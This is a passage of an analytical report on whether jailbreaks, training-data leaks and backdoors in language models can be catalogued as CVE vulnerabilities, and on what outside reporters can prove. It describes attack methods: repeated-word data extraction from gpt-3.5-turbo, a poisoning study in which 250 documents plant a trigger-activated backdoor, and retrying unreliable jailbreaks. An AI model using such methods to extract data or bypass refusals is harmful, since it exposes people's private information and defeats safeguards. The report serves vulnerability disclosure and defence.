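| Public chatbot, prompt usually works | Low | None | High | 7.5 |
| Public chatbot, prompt rarely works | High | None | High | 5.9 |
| Chatbot for account holders, prompt rarely works | High | Low | High | 5.3 |
| The same, but only the address leaks | High | Low | Low | 3.1 |
| Internal tool for staff who may already read the emails | High | Low | None | 0.0 |

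The weights could be identical in all five cases. CVSS guidance for software libraries partly addresses this by assuming a reasonable worst-case use. Applied to the model, that guidance would give a score of 7.5, which each company could then adjust for its own product.

It is harder to decide when an unreliable attack has "high" complexity. CVSS 3.1 gives the example of an attacker who must try repeatedly to win a race condition (a bug that depends on timing). CVSS 4.0 covers such cases in a separate metric, Attack Requirements, which has only two values. A jailbreak that works 15% of the time needs about seven attempts on average, which is hardly any effort for a program. Neither version sets a cut-off for the success rate, so two careful scorers could disagree.

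CVSS is even less suited to a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions. The jailbreak scores 0.0 however dangerous the instructions are, because CVSS has no base metric for violating a security policy.

### Severity scales for AI

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), mainly for AI agents. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 was due in 2026. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still listed that version in mid-2026.

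According to Spektion, AIVSS combines the CVSS 4.0 score of a published CVE with a score for the agent, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for mitigations. The agent's score depends on ten characteristics that can amplify the damage, such as autonomy and tool use. Non-determinism is one of them, so an unpredictable agent gets a higher score. But in CVSS, an attack that works unpredictably tends to get a lower score because it takes more effort. Both approaches make some sense, since unpredictable behaviour can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

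AIVSS builds on a CVSS score, so producing one for a model flaw remains difficult. OWASP's document also includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. On an ordinal scale, "high" is worse than "medium", but the gap between them need not equal the gap between "medium" and "low", so adding such ratings can make them seem more precise than they are.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from the summer of 2026, starts from what an attacker gains. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and scores a jailbreak on four points:

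- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the answer is not at all, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops.
- Breadth: how many different attacks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how much human effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

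The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the company has no quick remedy, or if an unreliable jailbreak has produced something very dangerous.

Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier outline in which a jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. A jailbreak that works 15% of the time would succeed within two tries only about 28% of the time. But a program could make 20 tries without human help and would succeed about 96% of the time, so the jailbreak might deserve a high score despite being unreliable.

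Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a model to find it today would score CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. A jailbreak's score could therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

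Anthropic has a stake in this measure. The bypass reported in June 2026 led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several weaker models could reproduce the same demonstrations, which would mean a low score for capability gain. That assessment may well be right, but a company shouldn't be the only one to assess its own model.

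The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it can't score the leaked email or the weapon instructions. It would suit a jailbreak that lets unverified users search for weaknesses in computer networks. Resilient Cyber criticises it for ignoring what the jailbroken model can do in a particular deployment, since breaking a customer service chatbot is much less serious than breaking an agent that controls a company's servers. AIVSS considers the deployment, and Resilient Cyber's author is one of AIVSS's founding members.

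Other proposals weigh different factors. 0din, which has its own Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more models and more companies' products. On Anthropic's scale, this could lower the score, because an attacker gains less from one model if others offer the same help. In November 2026, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a scale based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to Anthropic's first three points, so the large developers may be converging on one approach to jailbreaks. That approach would still leave many other model flaws without a score.

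### Intermittent bugs in ordinary software

CVE has never required a flaw to appear every time. CVE-2024-6387 is a race condition in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely. An attacker can take control of a server if a signal interrupts the program at a precise moment. Researchers at the security company Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to succeed. The flaw received a CVE ID and a severity score of 8.1, although each attempt was about 1,500 times less likely to succeed than the 15% jailbreak.

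Disagreement over severity isn't a good reason to refuse an ID, either. A CVE Record doesn't need a score, and scores have become less important for ordinary software. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA now bases US federal agencies' patching deadlines on a decision process that considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, instead of on CVSS.

A reviewer who failed to reproduce the OpenSSH race condition could still read the source code, see how the interruption caused the problem and check whether the patch prevented it. Reviewers can rarely do this with a jailbreak, so confirming one depends much more on repeated trials and on how well the reporter documented them.

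## What can an outside reporter show when weights and training data are withheld?

A reporter can run a jailbreak hundreds of times, document every attempt, and still not know which part of the product failed, which version was running, or whether a later change fixed it. How much of this the reporter can find out depends mainly on what the company has released.

### Four levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access from fuller kinds. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations, and lets testers retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For someone reporting a flaw, these kinds of access combine into roughly four levels:

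- Hosted model only: the reporter can send inputs and read the answers.
- Hosted model with extra outputs: the service also returns some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to its likeliest next tokens.
- Open weights without training data: the reporter can run the model on their own computer, remove everything around it, fine-tune it and keep a copy indefinitely.
- Weights and data both open: the reporter can also search the text that the model learned from.

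A reporter who can see token probabilities needs only one query to find how often a jailbreak makes a model begin its answer with "Sure", rather than the dozens of attempts needed to estimate that rate from text alone. However, a service may list only a few of the most likely tokens, and an answer that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal.

Companies that release a model's weights often withhold its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Of the five that release their flagship models' weights, IBM got full marks on five questions about the training data's size, contents and availability. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta got credit only for disclosing how much data they used, and AI21 Labs got none. Fully open models tend to be research projects such as Pythia, whose developers published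 its weights, training text and intermediate checkpoints.

### What a record needs and who knows it

The table compares the main details of a CVE Record with what a reporter can find out at each level.

| Field | Information needed | Who has it | Hosted only | Hosted, with probabilities | Open weights | Weights and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Name of the model or service | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
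| Version | Weights, system prompt and filters in use during the test | Company, or anyone who downloaded the model | Only if the company gives a version; otherwise a date | Same, but probabilities may reveal a change | Yes | Yes |
| Component | Whether the model, a filter, the system prompt or the application failed | Company | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, in the reporter's own setup | Yes, in the reporter's own setup |
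| Cause | What in the weights or data produces the behaviour | Often nobody | Rarely | Some clues | Partly | Best chance, but no guarantee |
| Affected range | Which versions have the flaw | Company, if it tests them | Only versions tested while in service | Same | Yes, for released versions | Yes, for released versions |
| Fixed version | Which change removed the flaw | Company, at best | Only that the attack stopped working | Same | Testable in a new release | Same, and whether the developer removed the data responsible |

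The CVE Program's requirements are looser than the table might suggest. A record must state the type *or* cause of a flaw, and an outside reporter can often recognise the type, such as the exposure of private information. The record should name a component only as far as necessary to identify the flaw. Dates can help identify the product, so a record could describe a chatbot as it behaved on 3 March. A CNA can also give a product the status "unknown", meaning that it might be affected. An outside reporter can therefore supply much of a record, but the missing details matter to anyone trying to act on it.

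### Checking a leak without the training data

When a model completes a customer's private email, the customer can confirm the match but can't tell where the text came from. The chatbot might have looked it up in a connected customer database, which would be an ordinary access-control bug with a different fix. With open weights, the reporter could run the model on a computer with no database or internet connection. If it still completed the email, the text would have to be in the weights.

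Most reporters don't have the original training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues developed a substitute for it while studying gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When they asked the model to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it did so several hundred times and then produced other text, some of it apparently from its training data.

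OpenAI had released neither the weights nor the data, so the researchers combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte set for comparison. They counted an output as memorised if it shared a run of at least 50 tokens with this set, and excluded repetitive text such as lists of numbers. To choose the threshold, they had compared recent news articles with older training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure.

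"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports that $200 of queries to gpt-3.5-turbo recovered more than 10,000 different passages of its training data, including an email signature with someone's contact details. The attack did not work on the other commercial models tested.

Their check rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses a lot. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, whereas the automatic check had found only 70. Neither method can confirm text that was never public, such as a customer's private email, so both work worst for some of the most serious leaks. A 50-token threshold also misses short secrets such as phone numbers. The researchers therefore looked separately for personal details in 15,000 outputs, and found that 16.9% contained memorised ones.

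Failing to reproduce a leak is much weaker evidence than reproducing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that gpt-3.5-turbo had already leaked, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to continue. It completed only 3.5% correctly. A triager who used this fairly obvious test could easily have concluded that the model had memorised very little.

A related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75% of the same passages. OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the researchers inferred that the passages came from the earlier training data that the models had in common. Outsiders can sometimes narrow down a cause by comparing models like this, even if they can't see the data. (The instruct model also returned token probabilities, which gpt-3.5-turbo did not.)

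Other people discovered the repeated-word trick independently in August 2023, but they did not realise that the model was reproducing training data. They saw the same kind of output but hadn't compared it with a large collection of web text.

For open models such as Pythia, Nasr and colleagues could search the actual training set, so they didn't need a substitute for it. A reporter with the same access can also count how often a passage appears and identify which documents the developer should remove.

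### Looking for a backdoor

A reporter who knows a backdoor's trigger can run the same prompts with and without the trigger. A reporter who only suspects a backdoor, perhaps because the developer collected text from a compromised website, has a much harder task.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed how little poisoned text an attacker may need. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

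One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested. The backdoored models wrote gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

In other experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The fine-tuned model performed about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. It also usually refused when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger. A tester therefore can't expect to find the trigger by trying phrases that are gradually closer to it.

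If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 250,000 years. An attacker might choose a common phrase that is easier to guess, but could also choose a longer trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions about the system.

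A reporter who finds a working trigger may still be unable to show what caused the behavior. The repeated-word attack on gpt-3.5-turbo looked somewhat like a backdoor, since an odd input produced abnormal output and some words worked more than 100 times better than others, but there is no sign that anyone planted it. Nasr and colleagues suspected that repetition acted much like the marker that separates documents during training. Someone with only the prompts and outputs would struggle to distinguish an accident like this from sabotage.

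CVE's rules specifically allow CNAs to treat malicious modifications to a product, including backdoors, as vulnerabilities. A reporter who can't prove sabotage might still show that the model's behaviour exposes data or violates a security policy.

With open weights, testers can search more systematically. They can calculate which input changes would push the model towards a suspicious output, or they can alter the model's internal representations directly. Casper and colleagues consider the second approach better suited to finding backdoors, but it is still an active area of research.

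Training data helps most when the tester knows what to look for. A tester could fairly easily find gibberish that follows a repeated phrase, but would have more trouble finding 250 fluent web pages. Souly and colleagues also mention earlier work in which attackers taught a model to respond to specific prompts that never appeared in its training data. Even a complete search of the data could miss such an attack.

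The threat may be more limited than it appears. Souly and colleagues tested fairly simple backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one type of backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it.

It is also hard for an outside reporter to establish which models a vulnerability affects. A backdoor in an open-weight model may or may not remain after other companies fine-tune it, so someone has to test each derived model. Outsiders may not know which models those are, since only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which models theirs were derived from.

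### Which part of the chatbot failed?

Suppose a jailbreak gets a hosted chatbot to provide weapon instructions. The model's refusal training may have failed, or a filter may have missed the request. The system prompt may also have contributed, for example by telling the model to stay in character during role-play. Casper and colleagues note that black-box testers can't study filters separately from the rest of a system.

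Testers can look for clues in the chatbot's behavior. A refusal message that is identical every time suggests a filter, as does an answer that disappears halfway through. If the company also lets developers use the model with their own system prompts, a jailbreak that works there too probably isn't caused by the chatbot's system prompt.

But these clues can mislead. The filter at DEF CON passed harmful requests back to OLMo, so a refusal could be in the model's own words even when the filter had detected the request.

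Outside testing has its own advantage, although *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* makes a good case for more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access because the results of black-box testing reflect how the system behaves in practice. Someone who tests only the weights might report a jailbreak that the finished product's filter would block. Testing the whole chatbot is appropriate if a record names it as the product.

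Which component contains the flaw matters more when a CNA has to count flaws, as in the earlier example of one jailbreak on five models. It also matters to other businesses that use the same model with their own filters. If the flaw is in the model, their products may have it too, while a flaw in the chatbot's filter may not affect them.

### When the attack stops working

Suppose the jailbreak succeeds in nine of 60 attempts on Monday and none of 60 on Friday. If the success rate were still 15%, there would be only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of 60 failures in a row (0.85⁶⁰). Something has almost certainly changed, but there are several possibilities:

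- The company retrained the model to refuse this kind of request.
- It added a filter that recognises the reported prompt.
- It changed the system prompt.
- It replaced the model with a different one under the same name.
- It began treating the reporter's account differently.

Only retraining or replacing the model can remove a flaw in its weights, and neither is certain to. To test a fix, the reporter can reword the prompt. If the new wording works, the company has blocked one version of the attack but left the flaw in place. If it fails, other wordings might still work. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know which tests outsiders use can change a model's answers to those tests without resolving the underlying problem. A company might do this in good faith, as a stopgap while it works on a better fix.

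A model's name may be an alias that stays the same while the company changes the model behind it. A report that gives only the alias and no date could become almost impossible to interpret within months. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that flaws can be short-lived when an organisation continually retrains its models on new data, and that attacks and defences may not carry over from one version to the next.

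The company may also change the weights, prompt or filters without announcing it. Two people testing on the same day might have different versions. Wan and colleagues quote Google's description of releases that may go to trusted testers and then to "a small portion of our user base". If a triager can't reproduce a flaw, the reporter may have been in a different release group.

The transparency index also covers whether companies disclose quantization, which means storing weights with less numerical precision to save memory and computing power. A company could offer the same model at different precisions through different sales channels, so the same prompt could occasionally get different answers.

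When a company retires a hosted model, outsiders can no longer test it. A reporter who finds a leak in the current model can't check whether last year's model had the same leak, unless somebody ran the right test at the time. Nobody needs to patch a retired model, but customers might still want to know whether it exposed their emails while it was in service. If the model's weights were open, anyone who kept a copy can still test it for the leak.

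### Why companies keep this information private

The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. But Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions, made some others stricter and scored a somewhat different group of companies, so the drop isn't a clean measure of growing secrecy. The low scores for training data are more informative. Companies averaged 15% on the five questions about the data's properties, and eight of the 13 scored zero. The scores describe flagship models from May 2025, so practices may have changed since.

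Companies have several reasons for withholding weights and data:

- Misuse: a company can't recall weights after people download them. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost completely removed a model's safety measures. Attackers can also use an open model to develop jailbreaks and then try them on hosted ones.
- Privacy: training data may include personal information. Publishing an entire dataset to help people investigate one leaked email could expose every other email in it.
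- Trade secrets and lawsuits: competitors could learn from a company's methods for collecting data, and copyright holders could find evidence for claims against it. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.
- Theft: weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Even limited internal access can be risky, because certain intermediate calculations could allow an outsider to reconstruct them.

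The case for withholding weights is fairly strong for the most capable models, but the case for secrecy about training data is more mixed, since avoiding lawsuits benefits the company but not necessarily anyone else. IBM satisfactorily answered all 34 of the index's questions about the data, computing power and other resources used to build its model, so secrecy is partly a choice. IBM may have had less to lose, though, as it estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost only $10 million.

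The EU AI Act may help a little, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Regulators have been able to impose penalties since August 2026. A reporter might learn from a summary that a company had used a compromised website, but probably not whether the data included a particular page or email.

None of these reasons explains why a company should conceal which version of a model produced a particular answer.

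### Is a hosted model like closed-source software?

Withheld model weights leave outside researchers with less to examine than private source code does. CVE has always covered closed-source programs such as Microsoft Windows, but users of those programs normally receive the binary, the compiled file that their computers run. Researchers can disassemble it into individual instructions, pause it while it runs and inspect its memory. They can also compare the files from before and after a patch to see what changed, and old copies remain available for testing.

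Outsiders can't do any of this with a hosted model. Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing of AI to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code. A hosted model is in some ways even less accessible, because researchers without a Windows program's source code can still examine its binary.

An open-weight model is more like a closed-source program in that it is a fixed file anyone can copy, run, modify and compare with later versions. But reading the file is much less informative, because nobody can point to a faulty line among billions of weights. As Musser and colleagues explain, flaws in AI models generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so part of the explanation may not be in the file.

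The comparison with closed-source software works quite well for an open-weight model's version, affected range and fixed version, but poorly for the cause. It doesn't work for hosted models.

Hosted models are better compared with ordinary hosted services, which CVE also covers. Outsiders couldn't examine the code behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, but EchoLeak still received a CVE ID. Outsiders' inability to inspect a system is therefore not a reason to exclude AI in particular. However, engineers at an ordinary hosted service can usually find the faulty code, even if they never publish it, while an AI company that finds a jailbreak in its own model may not know the cause.

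### Legal risks for reporters

Testing a model properly can require hundreds of queries, and 300 jailbreak attempts may look a lot like an attack. If a company's terms of service prohibit bypassing safeguards or extracting training data, a reporter may break them just by confirming a flaw. The company could then close the account the reporter needs for further tests, or threaten legal action.

The transparency index includes seven questions about monitoring after release. One is whether a company discloses its policy on safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against people who do good-faith research. Another is whether the company has a clear process for reporting flaws. IBM satisfied all seven. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI satisfied none, so researchers who tested their models had no published safe harbour or clear process for reporting what they found.

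Legislation hasn't filled this gap. Musser and colleagues reported that participants in a July 2022 workshop saw no need at the time to amend anti-hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI. In August 2026, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* reviewed bills on advanced AI models in seven US states, four of which had become law. The bills create no offence or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for security research done with these models.

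Disclose.io is mainly concerned with people who use AI to test other systems. It worries that a company with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse ambiguous requests. The same caution could plausibly affect people who test the models' own safeguards. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access that lacks or exceeds authorisation, so authorised tests don't count. But an outsider who tries to jailbreak a hosted chatbot may have no authorisation beyond the terms of service.

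A CVE rule added in August 2026 requires CNAs to provide a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning the ID or publishing its record. An AI company that accepted reports only through a bug bounty with a strict confidentiality clause could lose its right to decide first whether to assign an ID. The rule protects the request for an ID, but not the reporter's earlier testing.

### What a version log could add

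All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a change log for their models, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) don't disclose a protocol for numbering and withdrawing versions. Even when a change log lists a new model, a reporter may not be able to tell from it which combination of weights, prompt and filters produced an answer on a particular date.

A more useful log would give each combination its own identifier, and the service would include that identifier with every answer. The log would record when each combination was in service, which aliases pointed to it and which part had changed since the previous one. It wouldn't need to include the text of the system prompt or the details of a filter.

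The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders couldn't reconstruct the weights from it, but an inspector could later use it to check whether an archived model was the one in service at the time.

| Gap | What a version log would provide |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The exact combination, even after an alias changed |
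| Component at fault | A strong clue, if the attack stopped when only one part changed |
| Affected range | The dates of each version, but not whether untested versions had the flaw |
| Fixed version | When the company made a change and to which part, but not whether the change removed the flaw |
| Cause | Very little |
| Undiscovered backdoor | Nothing |
| Retired model | A record that it existed and when, but no way to test it |

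In the Monday and Friday example, the log might show that the company changed only a filter on Wednesday. The reporter would then know that the weights had not changed and that the company had mitigated the flaw without removing it from the model. Other companies using those weights without the new filter would know to run their own tests.

The log would have some drawbacks. A company that retrains its models continually would produce a lot of entries. Attackers could also learn when it had changed a filter and try the new one, so the company might reasonably delay some details for a few days. Outsiders would also have to trust the entries. A hash could help an inspector detect a false entry about the weights, but a company that secretly changed a filter could leave that out of the log, and the reporter would again have to guess why the jailbreak had stopped working.

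## What can the catalogue publish when only the company holds the evidence?

Suppose a reporter gets a hosted chatbot to complete a customer's private email, including her account number, in nine of 60 attempts between 3 and 9 March. The customer confirms that the text is hers. On 10 March the attack stops working, and the company replies that it has found no vulnerability and that the chatbot made up the text. The company has the logs, weights and training data, while the reporter has only the 60 saved answers and the customer's confirmation. CVE's rules cover most of this case, although they were not written for it.

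### Public and private reports take different routes

If the company is a CNA, the reporter has to go to it first, because the CNA with the most appropriate scope has a right of first refusal. What happens next depends on whether the flaw is already public, according to the CVE Program's rule 4.2.1:

| Situation | Who acts next | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public, and the company's written policy already rules out an ID | A Root decides whether there is a vulnerability | If so, another CNA must assign an ID within 72 hours of the Root learning of the refusal |
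| Public, and the company refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours | The same | The same |
| Private, and the company accepts that there is a vulnerability but won't assign an ID | The reporter can assign one if they are a CNA with suitable scope, and may otherwise go to a CNA of last resort | None |
| Private, and the company denies that there is a vulnerability | The reporter has to start a dispute | Set by the dispute policy |
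| Private, and the company is still investigating | The company | None, beyond a general duty to respond to requests "in a timely manner" |

The public route is faster in theory. In January 2026, members of the CVE Board discussed a dispute in which people had misunderstood the 72-hour limit. According to the minutes, the 72 hours should start only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. That is hard to reconcile with the rule for public flaws, under which a company's silence for 72 hours is enough to bring in a Root. The programme's list of significant changes for August 2026 doesn't include the wording from the minutes, so the confusion may well continue. A company that replies "we are looking into it" has neither refused nor stayed silent, and could probably delay a decision for some time.

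CNAs must reject a reserved ID if nobody discloses the flaw, and MITRE, as CNA of last resort, doesn't publish records for undisclosed vulnerabilities. So a reporter whom the company ignores has a reason to go public, which is risky if others could use the reporter's prompt to extract more customers' emails. The reporter could leave out the prompt and publish the product, dates, number of attempts and type of data. That would probably be enough for a record, but the claim would be harder for others to check.

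If the company isn't a CNA, it has no right of first refusal. MITRE prefers that the company request the ID itself, but accepts a request from the discoverer if the company is unwilling or can't be reached. MITRE doesn't coordinate between the company and the discoverer. CISA, the other main CNA of last resort, offers to coordinate disclosure, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lists AI among the technologies it covers.

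### What can a Root decide without the logs?

Rule 4.1.1 gives weight to a supplier's admission of a flaw but not to its denial. However, the rules don't let a Root demand the supplier's logs or model weights, so it may have to choose between a reporter who can't prove the cause and a supplier that won't show why it disagrees.

The standard is "reasonable evidence", which MITRE assesses only "to the extent practical". The leaked email should meet that standard, since the customer has confirmed the text and the attack worked nine times. The company could refute the claim with logs showing, for example, that the reporter had pasted the email into an earlier conversation. If it has such logs and refuses to share them, a Root could reasonably accept the reporter's claim.

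The case would be much weaker if the reporter had never seen the email and only suspected that the model had memorised customers' messages. A suspected backdoor with no known trigger is similarly weak. Both reports lack the evidence needed to show that the flaw exists, so the process should stop until someone finds more. With a jailbreak, the saved answers usually show what the model did. The dispute is about whether the model's refusal was a security policy, and the company's logs would do little to settle that.

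The attack stopped working on 10 March, but this does not prove that the reporter had found a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's policy on disputes (CVE Program, 2022), a patch for a bug does not demonstrate that the bug was a vulnerability, so a company that quietly changes a filter has not admitted to one.

The dispute the CVE Board discussed in January 2026 shows that a record can be published even when the supplier's CNA disagrees. That CNA did not consider the reported issue a vulnerability, but another CNA took the case to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. The minutes don't name the companies, but they mention an open-source maintainer, so outsiders could presumably read at least some of the code, which they can't do with a hosted chatbot.

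Even a reporter who wins the argument may not get a record quickly. When a supplier refuses to assign an ID and the case reaches MITRE, the case joins the other pending requests and gets no extra resources. MITRE notes that such cases are common with CNAs that have a "bug bar", a level of risk below which they don't assign IDs.

### Publishing a record that the company disputes

A record can also carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. Under the 2022 policy, a supplier can dispute a record when a reporter claims a vulnerability, the supplier maintains that the product works as intended, and there isn't enough information to prove either side right. This is almost exactly the situation with the leaked email. Some records start out as disputed, when people agree that a bug exists but not that it is a vulnerability.

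Under that policy, the CNA had three business days to acknowledge a dispute and another five to decide, with extensions. Anyone unhappy with the decision could appeal to the Root, then to the top-level Root above it, and finally to the Council of Roots, which could decline to hear the case. The CVE Program replaced the policy in July 2025 after people complained that the process was a "black box", according to its *CVE Announce* (2025). The new version was meant to have clearer guidelines and simpler procedures.

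Under the 2022 policy, a supplier could dispute a record that lacked the information needed to re-create the flaw. For a hosted model like the chatbot, that information includes the weights, system prompt and filters in use in early March, which the company has and the reporter doesn't. The company could therefore withhold the evidence and then dispute the record as incomplete.

Disputed records are rare. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member, counted them for runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). In early January 2026, only 120 of the 40,480 records with 2025 IDs, about 0.3%, were tagged as disputed. CNAs had rejected another 18 after a dispute. For 2024 IDs, the figures were 105 and 82, so the share of disputed records that are rejected varies quite a lot by year. Beardsley suggests several reasons for the low numbers, including that disputing a record may be so much trouble that few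 people bother.

These counts cover only flaws that received a record, so they omit any report that a company rejected and the reporter then abandoned. In August 2026 guidance for federal agencies, quoted in *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA describes CVE as "not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and adds that some are excluded. The absence of a record for a hosted model is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no flaws.

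According to the minutes of another CVE Board meeting, members disagreed about what to do with records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives make a final decision, while others preferred to keep both sides' views in the record for readers to weigh. Keeping both views seems more realistic for hosted models, because a panel without the company's logs would be guessing too. Publishing both would also give the company a reason to explain itself, since its explanation would appear beside the reporter's.

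### How thin can a record be?

A CNA could publish the leaked email as something like this:

| Field | Possible entry | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The company's chatbot | Which model was behind it |
| Affected versions | The service as it ran from 3 to 9 March | Whether the leak was possible before 3 March |
| Other products | The company's email assistant, with status "unknown" | Whether it uses the same model |
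| Type of flaw | Exposure of private information | Whether the text came from the weights or a connected database |
| Fixed version | None given | What changed on 10 March |
| Public reference | The reporter's account of the tests | The company's own findings |

A CNA may publish a record even when it isn't sure that any product has the flaw, because the minimum requirements call for at least one product listed as "affected" or "unknown". The CNA should resolve an "unknown" within a reasonable time, but the status can be permanent if nobody has investigated. This suits products built on a shared model, because the people writing the record often can't test every one.

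Rule 5.1.7.1, the August 2026 exception for missing causes, applies "if and only if" a CNA can't determine the problem type when it publishes. In the leaked email case, the CNA knows the type and must state it. It can then leave out the cause without using the exception.

The exception would matter more for a hosted AI agent that deleted a customer's files after visiting a web page. An outside CNA might not be able to tell whether the agent had followed hidden instructions, one of its tools had a bug, or it had permissions it shouldn't have had. The exception depends on what the CNA publishing the record knows, so MITRE could use it even if the company knew the answer, while a company publishing its own record could use it only if it didn't know. The CVE Program intends the gap to be temporary but sets no deadline for filling it, so the type could stay missing for as long as the company didn't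 disclose it.

CVE's rules allow a record to be published even when the company withholds the model's weights or training data. Such a record may be of little practical use, and records for hosted software vary considerably in how useful they are.

### Hosted services already have records

CVE once dealt almost entirely with products that customers installed. The "exclusively-hosted-service" tag now lets security teams separate flaws they have to patch from those that only the provider can fix. The tag wouldn't apply to an open-weight model that a company also hosts, because customers could be running their own copies.

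Since June 2024, Microsoft has published CVE Records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, was one of them. CVE Rule 4.2.2.2 gives some support for this practice. It recommends disclosing a vulnerability and assigning an ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act *or assess their risk*. A company whose staff used Copilot in early 2025 had nothing to install, but might well have wanted to know whether to search its logs for signs of data theft.

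EchoLeak's one-sentence record doesn't help much with that, because it leaves out when Copilot was vulnerable. Two records for OpenAI's hosted products, listed in CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List*, are more informative:

- CVE-2025-43714 covers ChatGPT "through 2025-03-30". ChatGPT displayed SVG files, a type of image that can contain code, instead of showing them as plain text, which let an attacker insert web content into the page.
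- CVE-2025-7021 covers Operator, an AI agent that used a web browser. A malicious site could show a fake full-screen browser window and capture the passwords a user typed into it. The description explains the trick step by step, though without any dates.

The ChatGPT record shows that a date can take the place of a version number. A customer who used the service only after March 2025 can tell that the record does not cover the version they used. But a date is imprecise if a company serves different versions to different users on the same day. Users install OpenAI's Atlas browser, so its record can use a version number instead. NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* gives the exact version that fixed the flaw, with advice to upgrade to it.

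All three flaws were in the interface or browser around the model. They are good precedents for hosted AI products and answer the objection that CVE can't handle software that outsiders never receive. They don't show that a CNA would treat a hosted model's own behaviour the same way.

Under Rule 4.2.10, CNAs should not assign IDs for products that "are not and were never publicly available". This does not exclude closed weights, because the product in these records is the service, which anyone can sign up for even if they cannot download its parts. The rule does exclude a model that a company uses only internally. A retired chatbot would still qualify, since it was once available. Models offered only to selected customers are harder to place, because the rule does not specify how many people must have access before a product counts as public.

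### AI developers as their own CNAs

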